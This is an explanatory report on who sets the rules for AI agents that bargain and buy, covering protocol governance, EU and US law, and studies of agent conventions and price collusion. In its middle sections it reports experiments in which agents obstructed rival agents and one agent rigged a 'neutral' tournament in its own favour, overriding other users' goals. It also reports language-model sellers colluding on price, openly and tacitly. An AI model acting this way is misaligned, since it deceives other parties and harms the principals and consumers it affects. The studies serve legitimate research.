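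In a small experiment, the regulator also put 350 questions from would-be shoppers, and 200 follow-ups, to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which sources the answers cited. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport. The regulator warns that the results, which concern product recommendations, have no statistical significance. The regulator's concerns about technical standards are based on what companies said in the consultation, and many of those companies have a stake in the outcome. Six companies and three public bodies spoke at the June hearing, but no consumer organisation did.

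The opinion cites a worldwide estimate from the data firm Sensor Tower that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the AI agent sector in May 2026. The regulator's definition of an agent includes ordinary chat assistants, so the figure doesn't measure who supplies agents that bargain or buy. In July 2026 no agent in France could complete a purchase from start to finish on its own. Still, if people eventually let their usual assistant bargain for them, these three companies' training choices would shape most deals. A roofer and a homeowner who both disliked Anthropic's norms could switch, but they would have few large alternatives.

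The Autorité de la concurrence says a shared protocol saves a small seller from building a separate connection for every agent and makes it less dependent on any one platform. Most respondents who discussed governance mainly feared that one company, or a small group, might capture the protocol and set its terms for everyone else. Some online retailers said that whoever controls the technical standard will control the sector. The regulator's official English summary, *AI agents*, also warns of governance "centralised in the hands of a single operator".

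Respondents said that no standard had yet won general acceptance, although the Model Context Protocol and AP2 seemed the most widely adopted. The opinion therefore describes a risk of monopoly rather than an existing one. It recommends that standards develop through open, transparent and collaborative procedures, without excessive influence by a dominant company. A2A meets this recommendation fairly well, since eight companies have one vote each. The Universal Commerce Protocol's rules of spring 2026 meet it less well, and two companies still controlled the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

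### Whether companies or governments should decide

Companies can argue that they write rules quickly. A2A went from announcement to a stable version in under a year, during which IBM merged its rival protocol into it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, released a joint extension to the Model Context Protocol seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation began. By contrast, UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting has been ready since July 2024 and may not yet be law anywhere. The engineers who write protocols also know where they fail, and can fix a badly designed field in the next release. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that its arrangement prevents any single vendor from controlling A2A, because direct competitors would not otherwise stay in the same project.

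That protects companies from one another. A company that dislikes a protocol can leave, build a rival or pay for a seat, but the homeowner never chose A2A and probably hasn't heard of it. Eight software companies can reach an honest consensus that suits all eight but costs households money.

The argument for public rule-making is about authority, and it holds even if officials know less than engineers. Whether an unlucky homeowner or an unlucky roofer should bear a loss is a question of fairness, which engineers can't settle with technical skill. Legislators have to face voters, regulators usually have to publish their reasons, and courts can overturn the decisions of both. Public rules also bind companies that would never have volunteered to follow them. No standards committee could have ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp. Public bodies can act quickly, as the Italian authority did ten weeks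 after Meta's new terms appeared, but it was enforcing an existing law, and writing a new one takes far longer. Public consultations also mostly attract people who have time to answer them.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, argued in its response to the French consultation that acting too early is as dangerous as acting too late. Regulators who act early would have to predict how a very unsettled technology will develop, and a wrong guess could suppress experiments that would have brought more competition. ICLE cites the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms. The act covers an AI feature inside one of those platforms but may not cover a stand-alone AI service, however large it becomes. ICLE thinks existing competition law is flexible enough, and points out that new AI companies keep entering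 the market and raising money.

Recent events give ICLE some support. The news article that the French regulator cites for the 84% figure reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time. Three companies may dominate, but their positions are still changing. ICLE's claim that AI has weaker network effects than earlier platforms is less reassuring for protocols, because it concerns models. One person's use of Claude does little for another's, but a protocol becomes more valuable with every business that adopts it, which makes an established standard hard to replace.

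Regulation can also entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. Several respondents told the French regulator that high compliance costs might favour established firms. If every agent provider had to pay $200,000 a year for an audit, that would add $2 a deal for a company handling 100,000 deals a year and $200 a deal for one handling 1,000. Exempting small providers would ease the problem but leave their customers with less protection.

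The French regulator concludes that governments should first apply the law they already have. Most respondents also wanted a stable legal framework, partly because new legislation takes a long time. If agents need specific rules, the regulator would start with guidelines, or with something like the Digital Markets Act's specification procedure, in which the European Commission spells out what a general duty requires of a particular company. It would prefer any new legislation to come from the European Union rather than from France alone.

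Under this approach, companies can settle how an agent writes down a date, since a poor choice is easy to correct and affects little money. Public bodies have a much stronger claim to decide who gets the money when a deal goes wrong. For example, a legislature could require every repair contract between agents to state who receives a forfeited bond, and leave the trade body and A2A's committee to choose the field. Without such a law, the choice can fall to whoever drafts the format. In PACT that was Sharma, whose default sends what is left of the bond outside the deal, though a homeowner with a ruined ceiling might have chosen differently.

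## Rules that agents develop among themselves

Agents can come to follow a rule that nobody wrote, because each one adjusts to what the others do until they all do the same. Such a rule is called a convention.

### How a convention starts

The roof deal left open whether "roof repair" includes carting away the old tiles. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a simple model of how a group could settle such a question with nobody in charge. Two randomly chosen agents meet, and the first uses a term from its memory, or makes one up if it has none. If the second agent already knows the term, both forget every alternative. Otherwise, the second agent adds the term to its memory.

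Suppose agent A tells B that removal is "included", and C tells D that it is "extra". B then tells D "included", so D knows both versions. If A deals with D next and also says "included", D forgets "extra", and three of the four agents agree. If C had dealt with D before A did, D would have forgotten "included" and the group would have split evenly. The order of a few conversations can decide who pays for removal. If removal costs $300, homeowners in a town that settles on "extra" pay $300 on top of the same quoted price. Baronchelli notes that slight changes to the model let several conventions coexist indefinitely, so neighbouring towns may continue to differ.

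Researchers have tried the game with language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents choose from a limited pool of words and interact only in pairs, with no central coordinator. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines how the result depends on who interacts with whom. Its agents remember recent encounters and score points for matching their partner, but not for agreement across the whole group. To run large groups for up to 100,000 rounds, the researchers replaced live models with tables, extracted from four models, of how likely each choice was after every possible set of memories. This makes the experiment practical, but an agent that follows a table can't notice a pattern and decide to break it.

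Agents that run on the same model may make the same choices without communicating. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name.

Many conventions help everyone who follows them. If every agent in a town uses "roof repair" to mean the same work, homeowners can compare quotes and fewer deals end in disputes over what the job includes. Without a convention, agents can waste a lot of effort. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Almost any rule for taking turns would have worked better. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on good practice, but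 cautions that its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

### Truces and tournaments

Agents with conflicting instructions sometimes invent a rule to end the conflict. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. It ran 120 four-hour trials for each model it tested. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to obstruct them in return.

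In 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, undid the damage, explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. But more capable agents were not reliably more peaceful. The Mythos models often shut the others out before resolving the conflict.

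In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a tournament that the best-performing version would win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, the agent described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The losing agents conceded, giving up what their users had asked for.

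A performance test is a sensible way to choose between programs, so the other agents had some reason to accept it. But the agent that proposed the test expected to win, and none of the users got to decide whether performance was what mattered.

Homeowners' agents could do something similar. Suppose three of them want the same roofer in the last week of June. One proposes that the roofer start with the largest damaged area, knowing that its principal has the biggest house. The others agree because the rule sounds fair, and the other two families wait until July. One of them may have water coming into a child's bedroom, which the rule doesn't take into account. The two families' records show only that the roofer was busy.

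### High prices without an agreement

Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each paying a wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel and left only a public board of listings, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny.

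Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but does not report how far above cost the matched prices were. That matters because strong competition can also lead sellers with the same costs to charge the same price.

Roofers' agents could keep prices high without communicating. Suppose a repair costs each of three roofers $4,400, and they share one job a day at a posted price of $4,950. Each earns an average of $183 a day. If one agent cuts its price to $4,900, it wins the whole job that day and earns $500, a gain of $317. The other two agents see the new price and match it overnight. From then on each roofer earns $167 a day, about $17 less than before, so after 19 days the cut has cost as much as it gained. An agent that learns this from experience stops cutting its price. Homeowners go on paying $4,950, and the records show no violation, because each has a valid signature and a price under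 the $5,000 limit.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude on price without being told to. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price for one seller over 300 rounds. After each round they saw both prices and their own sales and profit, and they had no other contact. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Under both, prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the profit goal than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales.

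Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The product cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would have charged, was 1.92. The agents' prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Real sellers will often use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets of four sellers with the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. It tested 11 mixes, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table shows six of the mixes. In its last column, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

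| Models behind the four sellers | Average price | Profit on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, so their poor profits are not evidence that they competed. Mixing models did not reliably protect customers, since sellers did better with Gemini and Claude together than with either alone. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model, so part of the pattern existed before any dealing began.

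Other differences between sellers bring prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents that both cared about long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. That fell to 10% when one cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, compared with 11% for four and 3% for five. A town with a dozen roofers might therefore face little risk of collusion, unless only three of them are available when the work is needed.

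Prices also depend on how sellers use their models. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high when they set a single price every round from a full history that included their rivals' prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other if they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally.

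All these markets are simpler than the roofing trade. Their customers are represented by a formula in which demand falls as prices rise, whereas a homeowner's agent can haggle, ask for more quotes or wait.

### Looking for a rule across the whole market

An audit record covers one deal, but a marketplace has the prices of every deal. It could compare $4,950 with repair costs, with prices in a town where people still write the quotes, or with prices from before agents wrote them. In one such comparison, a 2024 study summarised by Lee, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each job has little reason to make these comparisons, because it earns more when prices are high.

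Market data can also mislead. Roofers' prices may rise together because slate has become more expensive. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that several bidders can coordinate at the other side's expense while each one's record looks competitive, and that honest bidders' offers are often correlated too.

Reading agents' reasoning doesn't stop them from keeping prices high. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' written explanations of their pricing with what drove it. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's explanations were the most accurate, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. An agent can truthfully explain that it is watching its rivals and protecting its profit while charging customers the same high price.

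Replaying a market gives stronger evidence, because an investigator can change one thing and see what follows. They could rerun a month of roofing jobs with a different model behind one agent, or change what an agent has written to itself. Fish and colleagues reset their simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 replays, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

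*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses replays to test whether sellers punish a rival who cuts prices. Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price for one round, for example by 10%, and compare the other agent's response with what it does in the unchanged copy. Some response is normal, because in their game even a seller that cares only about current profit would lower its own price by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar its rival cut. Of nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts, by matching them in full. Others charged high prices for cruder reasons, such as sticking to certain numbers regardless of the currency unit.

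Homeowners pay $4,950 in both cases, but the remedy differs. If the roofers' agents merely keep charging the same price, a new roofer can win work by undercutting them, and the price may fall. A newcomer gains almost nothing by undercutting agents that match every cut overnight.

To run these tests, an investigator needs the agents and their instructions, memory and settings. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) considers an authority that can query sellers' frozen pricing policies, through disclosure rules or in a test environment. Language models are harder to freeze than ordinary pricing software. When Tran and Yu reran an unchanged copy of a market, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98% of calls, but models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45%. An investigator would need many replays to distinguish a real response from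 this noise.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and the roofers never made one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates silent coordination among humans because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents undermine this assumption. The roofing example supports the argument. If human rivals took a month to respond to the $4,900 price, the roofer who cut the price would first gain $9,500 and stay ahead for another 19 months. Agents that match overnight shorten the 19 months to 19 days. The paper also sets out the objection that laboratory markets may overstate how long such coordination would last where there are many firms or conditions change quickly.

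Regulators are looking beyond explicit agreements. According to Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has warned that competitors might share confidential data through a common pricing tool, and that algorithms which react predictably can soften competition. American authorities have pursued the theory that competitors who use the same pricing software in effect delegate their decisions to it. In Mondaq's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination*, Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, objects that choosing a good product is an innocent decision and that nobody in these cases has alleged direct contact between competitors. Seattle and San Francisco have banned such tools in housing, and New York's similar law faces a legal challenge.

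The theory could apply very widely if most agents run on a few companies' models, as the French regulator's market figures suggest they might. Under it, three roofers could share a "pricing tool" simply because they all use the same assistant.

Prompers, Ford and Plötz, in *Agentic AI*, warn that a company can't escape liability by saying that an algorithm made the decision. But a roofer who uses a pricing agent may not know what it is doing, and asking it may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered that it would not. It is also unclear which roofer to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which settled a few cents below it. Fining whoever raised the price would therefore miss the sellers who profited most.

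A marketplace could act without proving an agreement by asking roofers for sealed quotes instead of posting their prices. Their agents would then have no price to match, though homeowners would lose an easy way to compare. A law could go further and forbid agents to use rivals' current prices at all, while still letting them agree on what "roof repair" means. But it would also stop a roofer's agent from lowering its quote in response to a cheaper rival, which is how competition usually helps homeowners.

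## Showing people the rules and letting them object

A homeowner who suspects that roofers' agents have drifted into charging high prices has no written rule to complain about. Suppose instead that the marketplace sets every price with an arbiter, a program that equally splits the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's minimum, and one homeowner decides that this rule disadvantages buyers like them.

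The complaint has some merit. A homeowner with water coming into a bedroom might allow $5,400 for a repair, while a neighbour with the same damage above an empty loft allows $5,000. If the roofer's minimum is $4,400 in both cases, the first pays $4,900 and the second $4,700, so people pay more under the rule for being desperate. Roofers also use the arbiter every week and can learn how high a minimum to claim, while a homeowner uses it once in twenty years. A defender of the rule could reply that the desperate homeowner still pays $500 less than their limit, compared with $300 less for the neighbour. The two sides disagree about what is fair, so checking the arithmetic can't settle the dispute.

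### Where the complaint goes

The homeowner's bill shows a price but not how the arbiter reached it. The homeowner can find the formula in the terms if the marketplace publishes it. Otherwise they have to guess that one exists. They write to the support desk, where someone compares the price with the signed limit, sees that the arbiter worked as designed and closes the case. The support desk can't change the formula, and the marketplace may have no duty to pass the objection to anyone who can. The homeowner could also report the marketplace to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, but neither has to act on any one report.

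If the agents split the difference because of their training, the homeowner would have to notice the habit and write to the developer. On the open web there may be nobody to write to. Reid and colleagues examine who can act on each risk they study, and for some risks they identify no existing actor.

The roofer who can't spare $1,000 for the marketplace's compulsory bond is even worse off, because the support desk doesn't open cases for people without accounts. The marketplace can also reply that the bond is meant to keep out people who can't pay for their mistakes. It may be right, but it is judging its own rule and hears only from people who could afford to join.

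### How a stock exchange changes a rule

American stock exchanges are private companies that write rules for other people's trades, much as a marketplace does. Under the Securities Exchange Act, an exchange that wants to change a rule must file the proposal and its reasons with the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The exchange posts the text on its website within two business days. The SEC publishes a notice inviting anyone to comment, then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open a fuller review. If every extension is used, the process can take 240 days.

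The act bars exchanges from writing rules that unfairly discriminate between customers, so someone who objected that a rule disadvantages buyers like them would be making a legal argument. If the SEC approves the rule anyway, anyone the decision harms can ask a federal appeals court to review it. In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that asked companies on the exchange to have at least two directors from under-represented groups or explain why they didn't. Two advocacy groups sued, and in December 2024 an appeals court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight. People disagree about whether that was a good result, but court review let outsiders remove a rule, although it took more than three years.

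Fee changes are an exception. They take effect as soon as the exchange files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. A marketplace that wanted to raise the seller's share of the gap from 0.50 to 0.55, adding $30 to the price of the roof, would surely call this a fee change.

If marketplaces had to follow the full procedure, they would have to explain that change before making it. The homeowner and the roofer without an account could both comment. Trading firms, exchanges and their lawyers write most of the comments on technical changes to exchange rules, and a filing about roof repairs would probably draw comments mostly from roofing companies. Still, the SEC has to give reasons that a court can examine, while a marketplace's support desk does not.

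### What a broker owes a client

Realtid's Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that the researchers behind Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, compare agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers think agents may need an equivalent certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

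Best execution, a broker's duty to seek the best price, is mainly a duty to search. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires reasonable diligence in finding the best market for a trade, so that the price is as favourable as conditions allow. A broker can meet this duty and still miss the best price on a particular day. Firms must review the quality of their trades at least every quarter and publish reports on where they send orders. Customers can ask where their orders went over the previous six months.

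This kind of review can find losses that customers don't notice. In December 2020 the trading app Robinhood paid $65 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that poor prices had cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million in total, even after subtracting the commissions they saved. An individual customer would have lost only a little on each trade and might not have noticed, like a homeowner whose agent concedes too early.

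Regulators can measure such losses because shares have publicly quoted prices. Roofing jobs don't, but a duty to search could still work. A rule could require a homeowner's agent to get three quotes before accepting one. This would at least counter the first-proposal bias that Bansal and colleagues found in their simulated market.

The comparison with brokers also overstates the protection that financial companies currently offer with AI agents. Finder's *What happens to your money* reviews the disclosures of five platforms that introduced AI trading agents in 2026, and all five put the risk of a bad decision on the customer. Robinhood doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, although its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. Coinbase has registered its separate advice product as a fiduciary, which means it must put the client's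 interests first, but customers still take full responsibility for their own trading. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing AI as a fiduciary, observes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. It would require a fiduciary agent to act in the user's best interests and never use their information in ways that harm them.

### What platforms owe people in Europe

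The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, from 2019, requires platforms to explain their rules and decisions to the businesses that sell to consumers through them. A platform must usually give these businesses at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and changes made without proper notice have no effect. It must also describe the main factors in its rankings, give reasons for suspending a seller, run a complaints system and name at least two outside mediators. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover don't have to run a complaints system or name mediators.

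This law doesn't fit either complainant well. The homeowner isn't a business, and the roofer who can't post a bond has no contract with the platform. Even a roofer with an account gets 15 days to leave and has no say in the new terms.

The Digital Services Act covers consumers too. Platforms must disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, tell users about significant changes to their terms, and give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account. Users can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. By the European Commission's count, users have challenged about 165 million decisions with the platforms since 2024 and won roughly 30% of the time. Independent dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision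 in 52% of the cases they closed.

Those are good odds for people who appeal, though people with strong cases are probably more likely to go to an outside body. But each win corrects one decision about a post or an account and leaves the rule unchanged. The homeowner couldn't appeal a price set by the arbiter, because these appeals only cover decisions about posts and accounts.

An older European scheme was closer to the roof deal. From 2016 the EU ran a website where consumers could send disputes over online purchases to a dispute body if the trader agreed. Traders hardly ever did, and only about 200 disputes a year across the EU reached a dispute body. The EU closed the site in July 2025.

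The Platform-to-Business Regulation, the law for business users, may be repealed too. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal among the changes in the Commission's plan to simplify digital law. EU governments agreed their position on data protection and cybersecurity in that plan on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so the regulation still applied. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the regulation, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first.

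### Whether the AI Act reaches two agents alone

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, but they mostly don't cover exchanges between two agents with no human present. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, if nobody intends the output to reach a person. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the act.

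The duties apply again once a person is involved. If the roofer takes over the chat from the roofer's agent, the homeowner's agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. Developers often can't predict when this will happen, so the Commission wants agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. An agent should also identify itself to its principal at key steps, such as asking for authorisation or relying on another AI system's output.

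So the homeowner would know that an AI had bargained for them, which they already knew, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell them how the $600 was divided. Buying a roof repair also falls outside the act's much heavier duties for high-risk systems. Those duties start in December 2027 and cover areas such as recruitment, credit and insurance pricing, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

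### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a law that directly addresses AI agents that make purchases. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls Article 26 the most consequential provision for companies that build or use AI. When consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. They could change that choice at any time.

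If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Suppose a roofer pays the company behind the homeowner's agent 5% of each job, or $235 on this one. The agent could not close the deal overnight without the homeowner's confirmation, though an agent funded by subscriptions could.

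An experiment on human advisers suggests that confirmation matters more than disclosure. In 2005 Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A homeowner who reads "we receive a fee from this roofer" may likewise trust the agent because it was frank. Asking the homeowner to confirm helps only if they also see another quote.

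The proposal would do less for someone objecting to a rule. Article 27 would reduce what traders must disclose when both sides of a deal are automated, which is when people see least. Article 34 would let courts and authorities order companies to disclose how an online practice works, with protection for trade secrets. A court could use that power to obtain the arbiter's formula, but the homeowner would first need a claim. Personalised prices would be unlawful only where they are likely to harm children or vulnerable people and the trader knows with reasonable certainty who they are, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A homeowner with a leaking ceiling probably wouldn't count as vulnerable.

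Consumers, organisations and competitors could still sue over unfair practices, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only for practices that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, representing two-thirds of the EU's population. A national regulator would still oversee a roofing marketplace that operates in one country. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and Parliament and the governments have yet to negotiate it.

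| Regime | What people can see | When | Who can object | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-exchange rules | The full text and the reasons | Before the change; for fees, as it takes effect | Anyone | The exchange, with the SEC's approval; a court can strike a rule down |
| US best execution | Where brokers send orders | Every quarter, or when a customer asks | Customers, about their own trades | FINRA, with the SEC's approval |
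| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | New terms, main ranking factors, reasons for suspension | Usually 15 days before new terms apply | Businesses on the platform | The platform |
| EU Digital Services Act | Main recommendation factors, reasons for decisions | When the platform acts | Users, about decisions on content and accounts | The platform |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI, and whom it acts for | At first contact | National authorities enforce it | Nobody has to justify a bargaining rule |
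| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Conflicts of interest, key terms before confirming | Before the contract | Consumers, organisations, competitors | The trader, unless a court or regulator finds the practice unfair |

Only the first row lets someone who has never dealt with the rule-setter object before the rule applies.

### A register of rules and a summary of each deal

The exchange procedure could serve as a model for a public register of the rules that agents follow. An entry for the arbiter would give the formula, a plain explanation, the date it took effect, and who adopted it and why. It would also estimate who gains and who loses, stating for example that homeowners with urgent repairs will pay more. Companies leave out such statements unless they are required to include them. Each entry would have a deadline for objections and a published reply. Developers could file their bargaining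 norms in the same way. Anthropic already publishes its constitution for Claude, but publishing a document doesn't oblige a company to answer people who object to it.

The register would help people who already suspect a problem, but everyone else needs information with the bill, such as how many roofers the agent contacted, what rule determined the price, who paid commissions to whom, and where to object. The bill could also show the range of prices for similar repairs nearby. If the middle half cost between $4,300 and $4,600, a homeowner who paid $4,900 could see that most people paid less. The Autorité de la concurrence wants public authorities to ensure that users can compare offers effectively.

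Price comparisons can backfire, though. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mix concrete companies charged individual customers, hoping that buyers would shop around. Within a year, prices had risen by 15 to 20%. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that the published prices had helped the companies coordinate. Roofers' agents that watch one another's prices would respond much faster. A marketplace could reduce the risk by publishing price ranges for a whole region several months late, and withholding them where there were fewer than, say, 20 repairs, but the comparison would then be less useful to the homeowner. Publishing the rule itself doesn't carry this risk, because the formula doesn't reveal what any particular roofer charged.

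### Certifying representatives

A certificate for agents needs a test, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) offers a starting point. It takes five duties that a human agent owes a principal under American law and turns them into events that a program can look for in a negotiation's log:

- Loyalty, which means never accepting terms worse than the principal's limit.
- Obedience, which means staying within the authority granted and asking before going further.
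- Confidentiality about the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts.
- Candour, which covers false claims, including misreporting an offer to the principal.
- Diligence, which means pursuing other remedies when the other side stonewalls.

An agent succeeds if it reaches the correct outcome without breaching any of the first three. Sometimes the correct outcome is no deal, so an agent can't score well by agreeing to everything. The benchmark reports candour and diligence separately.

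Loyalty here is a low bar. An agent that pays $4,990 for the roof counts as just as loyal as one that pays $4,500, because both prices are under $5,000. The benchmark reports the money lost to poor bargaining separately, and a certificate would need to include it. Otherwise it would certify agents that follow orders but bargain badly, and Project Deal's participants didn't notice the losses from bad bargaining.

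Project Swap's second idea, testing whether the agent understood its client, is harder to do quickly. Suppose the agent has to predict the homeowner's choice between ten pairs of options, such as "finish in June for $4,700 or in July for $4,300", and needs eight right to pass. An agent that is right 61% of the time, as in Project Swap, would pass about 18% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would pass 93% of the time. A longer test would distinguish them better, but a homeowner who wants a roof fixed won't answer 50 questions.

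Brokers change little in the years after their exam, but developers replace their models every few months, and new instructions can change how the same model bargains. A certificate would therefore have to name the exact model and instructions, and lapse when either changes. The issuer would have to keep its test negotiations secret and replace them regularly so that developers can't train on them. If the company behind the agent paid for the test, the homeowner would have reason to doubt the result.

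### Auditors, seats and a public registry

An auditor with records of a year's repairs, the arbiter's code and the limits both sides entered could check whether people with urgent leaks paid more and how much a different split would have changed the results. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and requires those platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. These rules would not cover a roofing marketplace, which would be far too small.

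Access alone doesn't change a rule, so some proposals would give users a vote. ANEC, a publicly funded body for Europe's consumer groups, takes part in writing European technical standards but has no vote. FINRA's by-laws go further, giving members of the public more seats on its board than the brokerage industry has. A2A's steering committee could also add seats for consumers when it replaces its start-up arrangements. One or two consumer representatives among eight companies would rarely decide a vote, but they could ask why the protocol has no field for a deadline. The roofer who can't afford a bond would need separate representation, since homeowners may well want roofers to have one.

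In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a larger change, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. They propose an independent registry, in which governments would have a role, that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would come with a legal document that software can evaluate. Before the agent acts, the system would check the action against that document, including the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a kill switch.

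With such a registry, the homeowner would know whom to write to, even if the roofer's agent came from the open web. If a legislature banned charging more for urgent repairs, the agents' checks could apply the ban the same day. But the software would have to recognise an urgent repair, and a poorly worded clause would reach every agent at once. The checks would also enforce only the rules that exist, so the equal split would pass until someone changed the law. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, participants outside the framework and dependence on the framework itself among the limits. They leave open who should govern the registry, and the design has not yet been validated empirically. If governments made registration a condition of doing business, whoever ran the registry could shut a roofer out of the market more completely than a bond does.

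### Whether anyone would read the rules

Almost nobody reads terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, and reported in 2014 that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and that most of those read only a small part. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students join a fictitious social network. 74% skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed trap clauses in its terms of service, including one that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

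Financial disclosure has done little better. EU law required trading venues to publish quarterly data on the quality of their trades so that investors could compare venues. Investors rarely downloaded the reports, and the EU suspended the requirement in 2021 and later abolished it.

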